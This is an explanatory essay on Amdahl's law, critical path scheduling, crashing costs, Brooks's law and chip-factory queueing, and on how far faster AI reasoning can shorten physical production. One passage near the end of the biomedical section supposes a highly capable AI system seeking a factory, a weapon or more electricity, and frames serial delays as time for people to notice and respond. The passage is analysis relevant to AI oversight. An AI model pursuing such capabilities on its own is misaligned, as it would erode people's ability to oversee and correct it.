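# Serial steps and critical paths: how far faster thinking can shorten material production

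## Why a project speeds up less than its thinking steps do

A project that ends in a physical thing, such as a bridge, a vaccine or a new kind of battery, involves both cognitive steps and physical processes. Cognitive steps are made of thinking: design, analysis, planning, programming and writing. Physical processes include concrete hardening, cells dividing and ships crossing oceans. When only the cognitive steps become faster, the project ends sooner, but usually by much less than the gain in thinking speed would suggest. How much sooner it ends, and whether better design can remove some of the remaining waiting, depend partly on arithmetic that computer engineers worked out decades ago for a problem in their own field.

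### Amdahl's argument about computers

In the 1960s some computer designers hoped to get past the limits of the single machine by joining many processors together. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, argued against this approach in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed in everyday use were housekeeping (moving data and keeping track of it), and this share had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to run in sequence, so extra processors could not share the work. Amdahl thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the housekeeping, but that nobody was likely to cut it to a third.

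If housekeeping takes 40 of every 100 units of work, halving it leaves 20. Even if everything else took no time, the machine would run at most five times as fast (100/20). Cutting housekeeping to a third would leave 13.3 units and raise the limit to 7.5 times. Amdahl gave the range as five to seven.

His paper contains no equations, but the formula that now bears his name takes only a few lines. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let a share f of that time become s times faster. The accelerated part now takes f/s. The rest still takes 1 − f. The new total is (1 − f) + f/s, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

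speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

When a fraction f of a job's time is made s times faster, f/s approaches zero as s grows, and the speedup of the whole job approaches 1/(1 − f). Accelerating half the time can therefore at most double the job's speed. If 90 percent of the time is made ten times faster, the new total is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original, and the job runs 5.3 times as fast.

| Share of the time that becomes faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No time at all |
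|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In most of the table, the share of project time spent thinking matters far more than how much faster the thinking becomes. If thinking takes half the time, making it ten times faster makes the project about 1.8 times as fast, and making it infinitely fast would make the project only twice as fast. Speeding up thinking 100 times instead of 10 makes much difference only when thinking takes nearly all of the time.

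In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), Duraisamy applied the formula to whole fields of research. He guessed that AI could speed up perhaps 90 percent of the work in pure mathematics, which would limit the overall speedup to a factor of ten. For commercial aviation, where prototypes, certification and new production lines take up much of the remaining work, he guessed perhaps 30 percent, which gives a limit of about 1.4. Nobody has measured either share, but these illustrative guesses show how much the limit can differ between fields that use the same AI.

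### Finishing one thing sooner, or finishing more things

The best-known reply to Amdahl is *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It reports speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs calculated stresses in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, and 0.4 to 0.8 percent of their work was serial. For serial shares of that size, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only about 110 to 200.

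Gustafson's explanation was that people with a bigger computer run bigger problems. They refine the grid or add time steps until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. The work that can run in parallel grows with the problem, while loading the program and reading data in and out take about as long as before. So he held the running time constant and let the problem grow. Suppose the serial part takes a share s′ of the run on N processors and the parallel part takes the remaining share p′. A single processor would take s′ + p′ × N times as long to do the same job, and this ratio is the "scaled speedup". With s′ at 0.4 percent and 1,024 processors, it is 0.004 + 0.996 × 1,024, or about 1,020.

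Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas agree when they describe the same job. On a single processor, the serial part of the enlarged problem would take only about four millionths of the time, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives a speedup of 1,020. Amdahl asked how much sooner a given job ends, while Gustafson asked how much more work fits into the same time.

In material production, throughput (the number of units finished in a given time) can rise greatly while each unit takes as long as before. If a culture needs three months, a laboratory with one incubator gets one result a quarter. With ten incubators it gets ten results a quarter, but the first still arrives after three months.

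Higher throughput sometimes brings an answer sooner. If one of ten candidate alloys will work and nobody knows which, testing them all at once in ten furnaces takes the time of one trial, while a single furnace might need ten trials. The extra furnaces don't help if each trial depends on the result of the one before. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that scientific experiments often have to be done in sequence, each building on the last, so a large project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

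Throughput has bottlenecks too, and they have been measured well in software, even though it has no physical steps such as curing or growing. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up AI coding tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, including agents that work unattended, recorded 180 percent more code changes, worked on 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment, but the gains shrink from code changes to projects to releases with both the early tools and the later ones. Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the people who still have to review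 the code and launch the product.

Speeding up one step can even slow the next. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the vendor Faros AI that teams with high AI use merged 98 percent more code changes, while review time per change rose by 91 percent.

### The longest chain of steps

Amdahl's formula treats a job as a single sequence of steps. Most projects have several chains of steps running in parallel, and for these the share f can be badly misleading.

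Suppose a workshop builds a device around an electric motor. Choosing the motor takes one week, delivery takes ten, and assembly, which has to wait for the motor, takes one more. Writing the control program takes six weeks, but the programmer can work while the motor is on its way. Testing takes two weeks and needs both the assembled device and the program. The steps add up to 20 weeks. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another runs from choosing the motor through delivery and assembly to testing, and takes 14 weeks. This chain, called the critical path, sets the shortest possible duration of the project. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states the same limit for networks of software agents.

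The control program has float, which is the time a step can slip without delaying the project. Testing cannot start before the end of week 12, so the programmer could begin six weeks late without delaying testing.

If all the thinking took no time, the project would shorten from 14 weeks to 13, a speedup of 1.08. Those 13 weeks are the serial residue, the time left on the critical path when every cognitive step takes no time. Amdahl's formula, applied to the total work, gives a speedup of about 1.5 because seven of the 20 weeks of work are cognitive. The project speeds up less because six of those seven weeks were never on the critical path.

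The critical path can also change. If the program took 20 weeks, the longest chain would run through it and last 22 weeks. Instant thinking would again shorten the project only to 13 weeks, because the motor's delivery would then set the date. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes the same effect in chip design, where generating a circuit description faster may save no time if the description was already waiting for a mandatory review.

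A planner facing a slow step on the critical path can do one of four things about it.

Planners can shorten some steps by spending more money, which they call crashing. A workshop might pay for air freight, for example. But money cannot shorten a physical or biological step below its process-time floor, the shortest duration possible with a given material, organism and method.

The planner can overlap the wait for a part with an earlier step, for example by ordering the motor before the engineers have settled the design. If the design then changes, the workshop owns the wrong motor.

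Redesign changes the product or the method to remove the slow step or replace it with a different one. The engineers might build the device around a common motor that a local shop stocks.

Someone can also do the slow step in advance. Motors that a workshop keeps in stock took just as long to arrive, but they arrived before the project began, so they don't delay it.

Work done in advance can include information as well as goods. In a hypothetical example from Wang, a change to a chip design takes 20 units of time to write, 10 to coordinate and 70 to check. Writing 20 times faster reduces the total from 100 units to 81. If engineers can also reuse three quarters of the earlier checks, which adds 4 units of bookkeeping, the total falls to 32.5. Reusing checks therefore saves 48.5 units, compared with 19 from faster writing, though some design changes invalidate nearly all the earlier checks.

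Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, so it does not account for how better thinking might change that list. Redesign and preparation are cognitive work, and a very good engineer may save more time by finding a product that needs no ten-week delivery than by finishing every drawing in a second. But a redesigned product often needs tests that the old one had already passed, and stocking parts in advance helps only if somebody foresaw which parts the project would need.

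### A biomedical project of 36 months

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put numbers on these ideas for laboratory research. By general-purpose AI they mean systems such as large language models, which can handle many different tasks. They divide a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the result, and class only one of them, the carrying out of experiments, as physical. Their formula is Amdahl's in units of time:

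total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

The non-compressible part is the time that biological processes take, such as the growth of cells or of a tumour in an animal. The paper's worked example is a hypothetical project of 36 months, about the length of a doctorate. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, 3 of which are biologically fixed. The table gives the project's length in months for each combination of speeds.

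| | Physical work as today | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as today | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Thinking that runs 100 times faster shortens the project to 12.2 months, about a third of its original length. Nearly all of the remaining time is laboratory work, so infinitely fast thinking would save only one more week, and the next large gain has to come from the laboratory. If physical work also runs 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months. The fixed biological time is still 3 months, so its share of the project rises from 8 percent originally to 83 percent.

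The tenfold gain depends heavily on the assumption that three of the twelve physical months are fixed. If nine were fixed, as they might be in a long animal study, the project would still take 9.4 months with the same two factors, a speedup of less than fourfold. Hebenstreit and colleagues expect smaller gains in fields that rely on living organisms.

The researchers based the acceleration factors on 20 speedups reported in 16 publications, which they found by reviewing the literature up to March 2025. The speedups fell into two clusters. Many were below 3, and from these the researchers chose a factor of 2 for current systems. The others were above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive tasks, and from these they chose cautious values of 25 and 100 for a future system. In a typical high case, the PaperQA2 system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in about 8 minutes, while human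 editors reported needing 10 to 40 hours.

Such figures describe single tasks under favourable conditions, and some describe throughput. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, 16 at a time, where a chemist would have needed about half a day for each. The review counts this as a speedup of about 40. But the experiments made up 43 batches, and if the batches ran one after another, each took about four and a half hours. No single experiment finished close to 40 times sooner. A factor of 25 is therefore probably too high for a project in which every experiment depends on the last. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and ask researchers to report speed and throughput separately.

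They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers, each of whom had led or coordinated a study in a prominent journal, to compare the factors with their own projects. Those projects had lasted 72 months on average, twice as long as the worked example, and 73 percent of that time had gone on tasks the study classes as cognitive. All seven who answered about experiment design thought a factor of 100 was too high. Seven of eight thought the same about hypothesis generation, and seven of eight thought 25 was too high for carrying out experiments. More of them accepted the factors for paperwork, with four of seven finding the factor plausible for ethics approval and four of eight for writing the manuscript. All eight expected the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. One mentioned a study that measured an effect three months after treatment, a wait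 that faster analysis cannot shorten. Eight people are too few to settle any of this, as the study acknowledges, and they had seen a table of the published speedups before they answered.

The nine-task scheme also counts ethics approval and publication as cognitive, though much of the time in both is waiting. One study in the review found that peer review took 17 weeks, while reviewers spent about six hours on each review in each round. Making the reviewer think 100 times faster would save a few hours out of those weeks. Another study found that papers took an average of 199 days, or about six and a half months, to go from preprint (a public draft) to publication. If that much of the 24 cognitive months were waiting, the project would take 18.7 months with thinking 100 times faster, instead of 12.2. Habits and institutions cause this waiting, though, and a company doesn't have to wait for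 a journal to publish a result before using it.

Hebenstreit and colleagues ask how far AI could speed up the research methods that laboratories use now, and they deliberately leave out redesign. They exclude replacing experiments with computer simulation and using AI to pick the most promising experiments so that fewer are necessary, though they note that either could shorten the last three months. A very capable system might therefore take less than 3.6 months. That figure is for a project that keeps all its old steps, and it is based on the generous assumption that both factors hold from beginning to end.

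How quickly a highly capable AI system could act on the physical world depends on the same quantities. If such a system wanted a new factory, a new weapon or a larger supply of electricity, faster thinking would shorten the cognitive steps, but the remaining serial steps would determine when the project finished. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives the example of a perfect drug that is designed in seconds but still faces years of clinical trials. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) names the pace of chip fabrication and grid expansion as possible limits on AI progress itself, although the company thinks it unlikely that progress will stall. Amodei rejects both the view that intelligence would transform everything at once and the view that real-world limits would leave it little to add, and he expects its effect to vary from task to task. This variation matters for safety because,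 if every route to a dangerous capability contains a long wait that no design can remove, people have that long to notice and respond. A system that found a route without the wait, or a route that needed hardly any new hardware, would leave them much less time.

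## A chemical plant shutdown and the critical path method

A planner can find the longest chain in a five-step workshop project by eye, but building a chemical plant takes hundreds of steps. In the 1950s, the groups that designed, bought and built a plant's parts mostly made their own schedules, with little coordination. The chemical company DuPont wanted a better approach, and between December 1956 and March 1959 it paid for most of the work on the critical path method, a procedure for finding a large project's critical path and the cheapest way to shorten it.

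*The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) is a first-hand history of the method. Morgan Walker, a DuPont engineer, took the scheduling problem to the computer maker Remington Rand, where the mathematician James Kelley turned it into equations. In July 1957 they used a UNIVAC I computer to schedule a 61-job test case, a small mixing and packaging plant. They called the longest chain of jobs the "main chain" until 1959, when they borrowed the term "critical path" from PERT, a similar method that the US Navy had developed separately for its Polaris missile programme.

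The first live test was a $10 million construction project, for which six engineers made a plan alongside DuPont's regular schedulers. Kelley and Walker (1959) reported in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* that only about 10 percent of the jobs were critical. Seven of the 156 deliveries were also critical, and the regular schedulers had overlooked three of them. Computer calculations showed that the project could finish two months early at no extra cost, or four months early for 1 percent more in variable direct cost. But nobody ran the project by this schedule, so these gains were never tested in practice, and Kelley and Walker acknowledged that the first two months might have come from errors or padding in the original estimate.

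The planners chose a maintenance shutdown at DuPont's works in Louisville because they needed a shorter project to watch the method from beginning to end. The plant made an intermediate for neoprene, a synthetic rubber, that could detonate by itself, so workers could do little or no maintenance during production. Nobody knew exactly what repairs a reactor needed until workers had opened it, but most jobs came up in every shutdown. The planners therefore computed a small library of typical schedules and picked the closest one each time. Unexpected repairs usually fitted into the float of the jobs that weren't critical.

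Kelley and Walker reported that the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, "mainly from the better analysis", and expected faster work on the critical jobs to reduce it to 78. If they were right about the cause, most of the 26 percent reduction came from doing familiar jobs in a better order. They also said that the extra production had paid for the method's development five times over. These figures come from the method's developers, who were selling courses in it by the end of 1959. They did not say how many shutdowns they had averaged, or how they had separated the effect of the network from the effect of the extra attention that a test brings.

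### Earliest times, latest times and float

The method needs a list of steps, with the duration of each and the steps it has to wait for. Suppose a company wants to build a small chemical unit (the durations here are invented). Design takes 10 weeks. Three steps can start when it is finished: getting a permit (16 weeks), ordering a pressure vessel (30 weeks) and writing the control software (20 weeks). Site works take 8 weeks and have to wait for the permit, and the concrete then cures for 4 weeks. Installation takes 5 weeks and needs both the vessel and the cured concrete. Commissioning, in which engineers start the unit up and test it, takes 6 weeks and needs both the installed unit and the software.

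The planner first works forward from week 0, which is called the forward pass:

earliest start = the latest of the earliest finishes of all the steps it waits for

earliest finish = earliest start + duration

The concrete has cured by week 38, but installation cannot start until the vessel arrives in week 40. Installation ends in week 45, and commissioning ends in week 51.

In the backward pass, the planner starts from week 51 and works out how late each step could finish without delaying the project:

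latest finish = the earliest of the latest starts of all the steps that wait for it

latest start = latest finish − duration

A step's float is its latest start minus its earliest start.

| Step | Duration | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Permit | 16 | 10 | 26 | 12 | 28 | 2 |
| Vessel order | 30 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
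| Control software | 20 | 10 | 30 | 25 | 45 | 15 |
| Site works | 8 | 26 | 34 | 28 | 36 | 2 |
| Concrete curing | 4 | 34 | 38 | 36 | 40 | 2 |
| Installation | 5 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 45 | 0 |
| Commissioning | 6 | 45 | 51 | 45 | 51 | 0 |

Design, the vessel order, installation and commissioning have no float, so they form the critical path. The permit, the site works and the curing share two weeks of float. If the permit comes two weeks late, the site works and the curing have no float left.

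### Instant thinking in the eight-step project

The cognitive steps in this project, design and control software, account for 30 of the 99 weeks of summed durations. If both took no time, the project would shorten from 51 weeks to 41, a speedup of 1.24. Amdahl's formula, applied to their share of the summed durations, would predict a speedup of 1.43.

All ten weeks come from design. The software takes twice as long as the design, but it was never on the critical path, like the control program in the motor workshop. Amdahl's formula gives the right answer if f is the cognitive share of the critical path (10 weeks out of 51), but only as long as the same path stays critical.

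Suppose the engineers redesign the unit around a standard vessel that a dealer has in stock. The vessel then arrives in week 8 instead of week 30, but the project shortens by only two weeks, from 41 to 39, because the concrete is not ready until week 28. If the company also finds a site where the permit takes 4 weeks, the project shortens to 27 weeks.

| | Thinking at ordinary speed | Thinking takes no time |
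|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 51 | 41 |
| Vessel from stock | 49 | 39 |
| Four-week permit | 51 | 41 |
| Both | 37 | 27 |

The stock vessel alone saves two weeks and the faster permit alone saves none, but together they save 14 weeks. Once the planner removes a delay, the next-longest chain of steps determines how long the project takes, so nobody can say how much time an improvement will save without knowing which others the company will make. An improvement that saves no time in a trial may save months once something else has changed.

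The two changes together save 14 weeks, while instant thinking alone saves 10. They also increase the proportional benefit of fast thinking, since instant thinking would then shorten the project from 37 weeks to 27, a speedup of 1.37. The speed of programming still makes no difference. With instant design and programming at ordinary speed, the software would be ready in week 20, one week before installation ends. But if the builders then used a concrete that cured in one week instead of four, installation would end in week 18, and programming would delay the project.

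### The price of a shorter project

Kelley and Walker gave every job a normal duration, at which its direct cost (labour, equipment and materials) is lowest, and a crash duration, below which no amount of money can shorten it. Between the two they usually drew a straight line, whose steepness is the cost slope:

cost slope = (crash cost − normal cost) ÷ (normal duration − crash duration)

The computer started with every job at its normal duration. It then shortened the critical path in the cheapest way, checked whether other chains had become critical, and repeated this until the project could not be shortened further. This produced a curve showing the lowest direct cost for each possible project length.

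At the US Naval Postgraduate School, Mercier and Nunnally (1965) worked through a small example in *The Critical Path Method*, in which a workshop makes a machine component from two parts. At normal speed, the job takes 6 units of time and costs $100. Their figures for the separate tasks give the following cost curve.

| Project duration | Direct cost | Price per unit of time saved since the previous row |
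|---|---|---|
| 6 | $100 | |
| 5 | $105 | $5 |
| 4.5 | $110 | $10 |
| 4 | $125 | $30 |
| 3 | $165 | $40 |

The price rises partly because a sensible planner makes the cheapest savings first, and partly because shortening one chain makes others critical. At a duration of 4, making the first part takes as long as making and polishing the second, so any further saving has to come from a step they share or from paying to speed up both. Kelley and Walker's planners also allowed for congestion, since workers in a larger crew get in each other's way. Swanson (1973), in *Linear programming*, assumed for this kind of calculation that a second round of crashing costs more per day than the first. In his example, shortening one job costs an extra $40 for the first day saved and $50 for each of the next two.

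The machine workshop cannot cut its total time below 3 units. It could still pay $5 to speed up one task, but that would not shorten the total, because every step on another critical chain is already at its crash duration. Some steps cannot be shortened gradually. Kelley pointed out that builders can pour ordinary or quick-setting concrete, but cannot choose a curing time in between.

Crashing can still pay for itself, because a shorter project saves on daily overheads such as managers' salaries. In Swanson's example these overheads are $70 a day. One chain of steps alone would take 26 days at normal speed, but the cheapest plan for the whole project takes 19. Crashing steps that have float wastes money. Walker recalled that managers at DuPont had responded to suspected delays by adding labour to every job, a habit he called "commonplace and stupid". About 10 percent of the jobs were critical,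 so most of that labour could not bring the finishing date forward.

### Adding people to a late project

The crash durations at DuPont were based on the assumption that a larger crew finishes sooner, even if congestion makes it less efficient. This may be false for work that people have to coordinate closely. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) wrote that managers of software projects planned in "man-months" as if people and months were interchangeable. He argued that they are interchangeable for picking cotton, where workers don't need to talk to each other, but not at all when each step has to follow the last. His example was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it.

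Most software lies between these extremes. New people need training, which takes time from those who already know the work. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people form 3 pairs and five form 10. Brooks summed this up in what he called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

In Brooks's example, three people have four months for a task of 12 worker-months, but the first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine worker-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two work, which leaves seven worker-months. Five people could do that in 1.4 months, so the project would take 4.4 months in total, missing its deadline but still beating the five months the original team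 would have needed without help. Brooks argued that this gain disappears because dividing the task among five people instead of three wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. He did not put numbers on those losses, and he admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification. The example shows how extra people can fail to help, but whether they delay the project further depends on how large those losses are.

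AI agents running in parallel face the same limits. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) timed teams of one to five agents on sets of 20 programming subtasks, assigned in advance. When 18 of the subtasks were independent, larger teams finished sooner, though the overall speedup was smaller than Amdahl's formula allows. When 16 depended on one another, extra agents saved almost no time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured success instead of time and gave teams and single agents the same computing budget. Teams did up to 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily, and 39 to 70 percent worse on planning tasks in which each step constrains the next.

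Better AI models may coordinate with less waste, and a copy of an AI system that already knows a project might not need the month of training in Brooks's example. But the work of fitting everyone's contributions together, which Brooks also described, could grow. Liang argues that people who direct AI agents each produce more work for all their colleagues to integrate with their own, so the best team may be smaller than before. This prediction comes from a mathematical model and concerns teams of people.

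### Why uncertain chains finish late

The forward pass treats every duration as known. When durations are uncertain, a project tends to finish later than the calculated date, even if every estimate is right on average.

The reason is that a step with several predecessors has to wait for the slowest. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office, gives a simple example. If two independent chains of work each have a 60 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36 percent. With three such chains, it is 22 percent. In a real schedule for a Coast Guard cutter, 57 steps led into one milestone. If each step had a 95 percent chance of being on time and they were independent, the milestone would have about a 5 percent chance of being on time.

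The same thing happens to average dates. In the eight-step project, the vessel should arrive in week 40 and the concrete should be ready in week 38. Suppose each is equally likely to be four weeks early or four weeks late, independently of the other. The four equally likely combinations allow installation to start in week 36, 42, 44 or 44, which averages to week 41.5. That is a week and a half later than planned, although neither chain is late on average. A late vessel always delays installation, but an early one brings it forward only if the concrete is early too. The effect would disappear if the same cause, such as a strike, always made both chains late at once.

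Kelley and Walker raised this objection to PERT. Its users estimated an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic duration for every job, but then calculated the dates from the averages alone, which made all the dates too early. Vice Admiral Raborn nevertheless credited PERT with saving a year on Polaris, according to PMI's *They wrote the book*, though that is the Navy's judgement of its own programme.

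Shortening a project tends to make this problem worse, because more chains become close to critical. With thinking at ordinary speed, the stock vessel and the four-week permit cut the software's float from 15 weeks to one, so a two-week slip by the programmers would now delay the whole project. Faster programming would remove that possible source of delay even though the software is not on the critical path, a benefit that a calculation with fixed durations does not count.

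### How much better planning can gain by itself

Planning is also a cognitive step, and it can change a project's length by much more than the time spent planning. When Kelley and Walker taught the method, they gave each class the same 16 jobs for renewing a pipeline, with fixed durations. A class of 20 to 30 people typically produced nine or ten different networks, which took between 270 and 380 hours. The longest plan took about 40 percent more time than the shortest because of the order of the jobs. The shortest plan isn't always the best, since it may need more workers at once or leave less room for accidents.

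Planning also matters when people or equipment are scarce. In the early 1960s Kelley and colleagues ran computer experiments on the schedule for a submarine overhaul, which needed 259 workers at its peak. Cutting the peak by 42 percent delayed the project by 14 percent. They could cut it by about 40 percent with a delay of less than 4 percent by changing only the starting times, holding back certain jobs with a lot of float until after the peak.

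A planner could also shorten the eight-step project without speeding up any step. Suppose four weeks of design are enough to order the vessel and apply for the permit. If the company does both in week 4, while the engineers finish the rest of the design, the project takes 45 weeks instead of 51. But a later design change could make the vessel useless or the permit invalid. The six weeks saved would not add to the saving from instant thinking, because overlapping a step with design saves nothing if design is instant.

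Plans also go out of date. During the $10 million construction test, design changes and other decisions altered about 40 percent of the plan within two months, and revising it took about a tenth of the original effort. Swanson recommended recalculating the cheapest plan as jobs finish early or late, though he expected diminishing gains from doing so more often. Planners in 1959 needed between a day and six weeks to analyse a project. A system that could do it in minutes could reconsider the order of work after every late delivery, if someone reported the delay promptly.

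Once the order of work is as good as it can be, the work cannot finish sooner than the critical path allows. Kelley thought that drawing the network carefully and calculating the earliest and latest times and the float gave 90 percent of the value of such methods. If so, a company that already does this well has less to gain from a better scheduler than Louisville did in 1959. Most further gains would have to come from changing the steps themselves, as the engineers did when they chose a vessel already in stock.

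## A silicon wafer in a chip factory: working time and waiting time

A silicon wafer, the thin disc on which a factory makes many computer chips at once, goes through as many as 1,400 steps, most of which take minutes or hours. A wafer of the most advanced chips spends about four months in the factory, mostly waiting for machines. In the eight-step project, a planner could replace the one slow delivery, but a chip factory has no such step. Better planning can shorten the wait, although the queues also depend on how busy the owner keeps the machines.

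### One wafer's route

A wafer starts as a blank slice of a silicon crystal. Wafers usually travel in lots of 25, each lot in a closed box that overhead carriers move from machine to machine.

The factory builds the chips layer by layer. For a typical layer, machines clean the wafer, deposit a thin film on it and coat the film with a light-sensitive material called photoresist. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. Developing the photoresist leaves parts of the film bare, and an etching machine removes those parts. Other machines strip off the remaining photoresist and inspect the result. Some layers also need heating in a furnace, or a beam of charged atoms that changes how the silicon conducts electricity. The wafer then repeats the process for the next layer, often in the same machines, because they cost too much to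 duplicate for every layer.

Factories measure their speed in days per mask layer. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (2017), Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, put the average at 1 to 1.5 days and the best at 0.8. The electronics website EmbeddedRelated compared several published figures and estimated 1 to 2 days, probably nearer 2. Chips of the 28-nanometre generation, which came into production around 2011, have 40 to 50 mask layers, and Leachman expected 80 to 85 for the 7-nanometre generation. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical cycle time of 120 days for today's 2-nanometre generation. If 1,400 steps fill those 120 days, the wafer completes one about every two hours.

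Faster machines have not prevented this growth. Lithography machines went from processing about 100 wafers an hour to 275, but the number of layers and repeated exposures grew faster. "It takes much longer to make chips," Leachman said, even though factories had become much better run.

In the forum post *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, jms_embedded took published cycle times to be three to five times the working time, which gives 5 to 16 hours of work per layer. At the same ratio, a 120-day cycle would contain 24 to 40 days of work and 80 to 96 days of waiting. This is a rough estimate, but Semiconductor Engineering also reported that waiting was the largest part of cycle time. Even the working time includes some waiting. A wafer might spend one minute under the lithography machine, but its lot cannot leave until all the wafers are finished, which Leachman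 said could take 45 minutes.

After a wafer leaves the factory, packaging and testing can take another six weeks. The US Semiconductor Industry Association added this to a cycle of up to 20 weeks and called the total, 26 weeks, the lead time. EmbeddedRelated points out that the real lead time can be much longer because the customer may also have to wait for production to begin. Some manufacturers shorten it by doing the slow steps in advance. Pericom Semiconductor kept partly processed wafers that it could finish as different products in as little as five weeks. It also kept finished but unpackaged chips that it could deliver within three weeks.

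### How many wafers are in the factory

Little's law connects the number of wafers in a factory to the time each one spends there:

units in process = throughput × cycle time

A factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and takes 90 days to finish each one has 90,000 wafers in process. If each wafer is being worked on for a third of that time, about 60,000 are waiting at any moment. Little's law, which gives the total in process, holds for long-run averages in any stable system, whatever order the wafers are processed in.

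If the factory removed all the waiting, its cycle would fall to 30 days and it would have 30,000 wafers in process, but it would still finish 1,000 a day. A customer who receives a steady supply would notice no difference once the change was over, but an engineer who needed the result of one wafer before starting the next would get it 60 days sooner.

The law also implies that higher throughput shortens the cycle if the number of wafers in process stays the same. With 90,000 wafers in process, a 1 percent rise in throughput cuts the cycle from 90 days to about 89.

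### Why busy machines have long queues

The British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation in 1961 for the average wait at a single machine:

waiting time ÷ working time ≈ u/(1 − u) × (a² + w²)/2

Here u is the machine's utilisation, the share of the time it is busy. The variable a measures how irregular arrivals are, and equals the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by its average. The variable w is the same ratio for the working times. With ordinary variability, a and w are both about 1, so the second factor is also about 1. The table gives the average wait as a multiple of the working time.

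| Utilisation | Ordinary variability | Second factor halved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 |

Queues form because a machine cannot save idle time for later. If no lot arrives for an hour, that hour of capacity is lost, and if three lots then arrive together, two have to wait. A machine with plenty of spare time soon clears the backlog, but one that is busy 95 percent of the time clears it so slowly that more lots often arrive before it has finished.

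The formula gives no waiting time when arrivals and working times are perfectly regular. EmbeddedRelated contrasts chip factories with bottling plants, where every bottle moves in step with the others. Wafers cannot easily move in step because some furnaces process several lots at once while other machines take one wafer at a time, machines break down, and lots return to the same machine at different stages of production.

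A factory owner can shorten the queues by buying more machines. Reducing utilisation from 95 to 80 percent takes about 19 percent more machines for the same output. By Kingman's formula, this cuts the wait from 19 times the working time to 4 times. This is crashing, and it is expensive because the machines cost millions of dollars each.

A better scheduler can reduce the irregularity instead, and the owner can use the gain to shorten waits or raise output. If scheduling halved the second factor, wafers would wait half as long at a machine running at 80 percent utilisation. Or the owner could keep the old wait and run the machine at 89 percent, for 11 percent more output.

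Real factories have groups of similar machines, and the next lot can go to whichever is free. This makes queues shorter than the single-machine formula predicts, which helps explain how a busy factory can keep its total cycle time to three to five times the working time.

### Urgent lots and the lots behind them

Factories move some lots to the front of every queue. These "hot lots" often carry test wafers for a new process or the first samples of a new product. The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus promises them in 15 days, compared with 50 for its ordinary lots, according to van Gerven.

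INFICON, which sells factory software, explains in *New Metric* that an urgent lot's processing time adds to the wait of every lot already in the queue. If ten lots are waiting and each takes an hour, an eleventh that jumps to the front starts ten hours sooner and delays each of the others by an hour.

Suppose 100 lots take 90 days each, and priority cuts that to 30 days for five of them. If the total waiting stays the same, the other 95 take about 93 days each, which few customers would mind. If half the lots get priority and still take only 30 days, the other half take 150 days each.

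In simulations reported in *Trade-offs in cycle time management*, a higher share of hot lots, which are given priority, dramatically increased both the average cycle time of the other lots and its spread. Shinde, in *Modeling and Simulation of a Semiconductor Manufacturing Fab for Cycle Time Analysis*, simulated the production of two Intel processors and found that a priority rule shortened the cycle time for one and lengthened it for the other. So a factory can rush a few test wafers through without any new technology, but it cannot speed up its whole output this way.

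### Goldratt's bottleneck

The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt built his theory of constraints on the idea that one bottleneck limits a system's throughput. His best-known line, quoted in the software essay *TBM 427*, is "An hour saved at a non-bottleneck is a mirage." A manager should find the bottleneck, get as much as possible out of it, run everything else to support it, and only then pay to expand it. If something else has become the bottleneck by then, the manager starts again.

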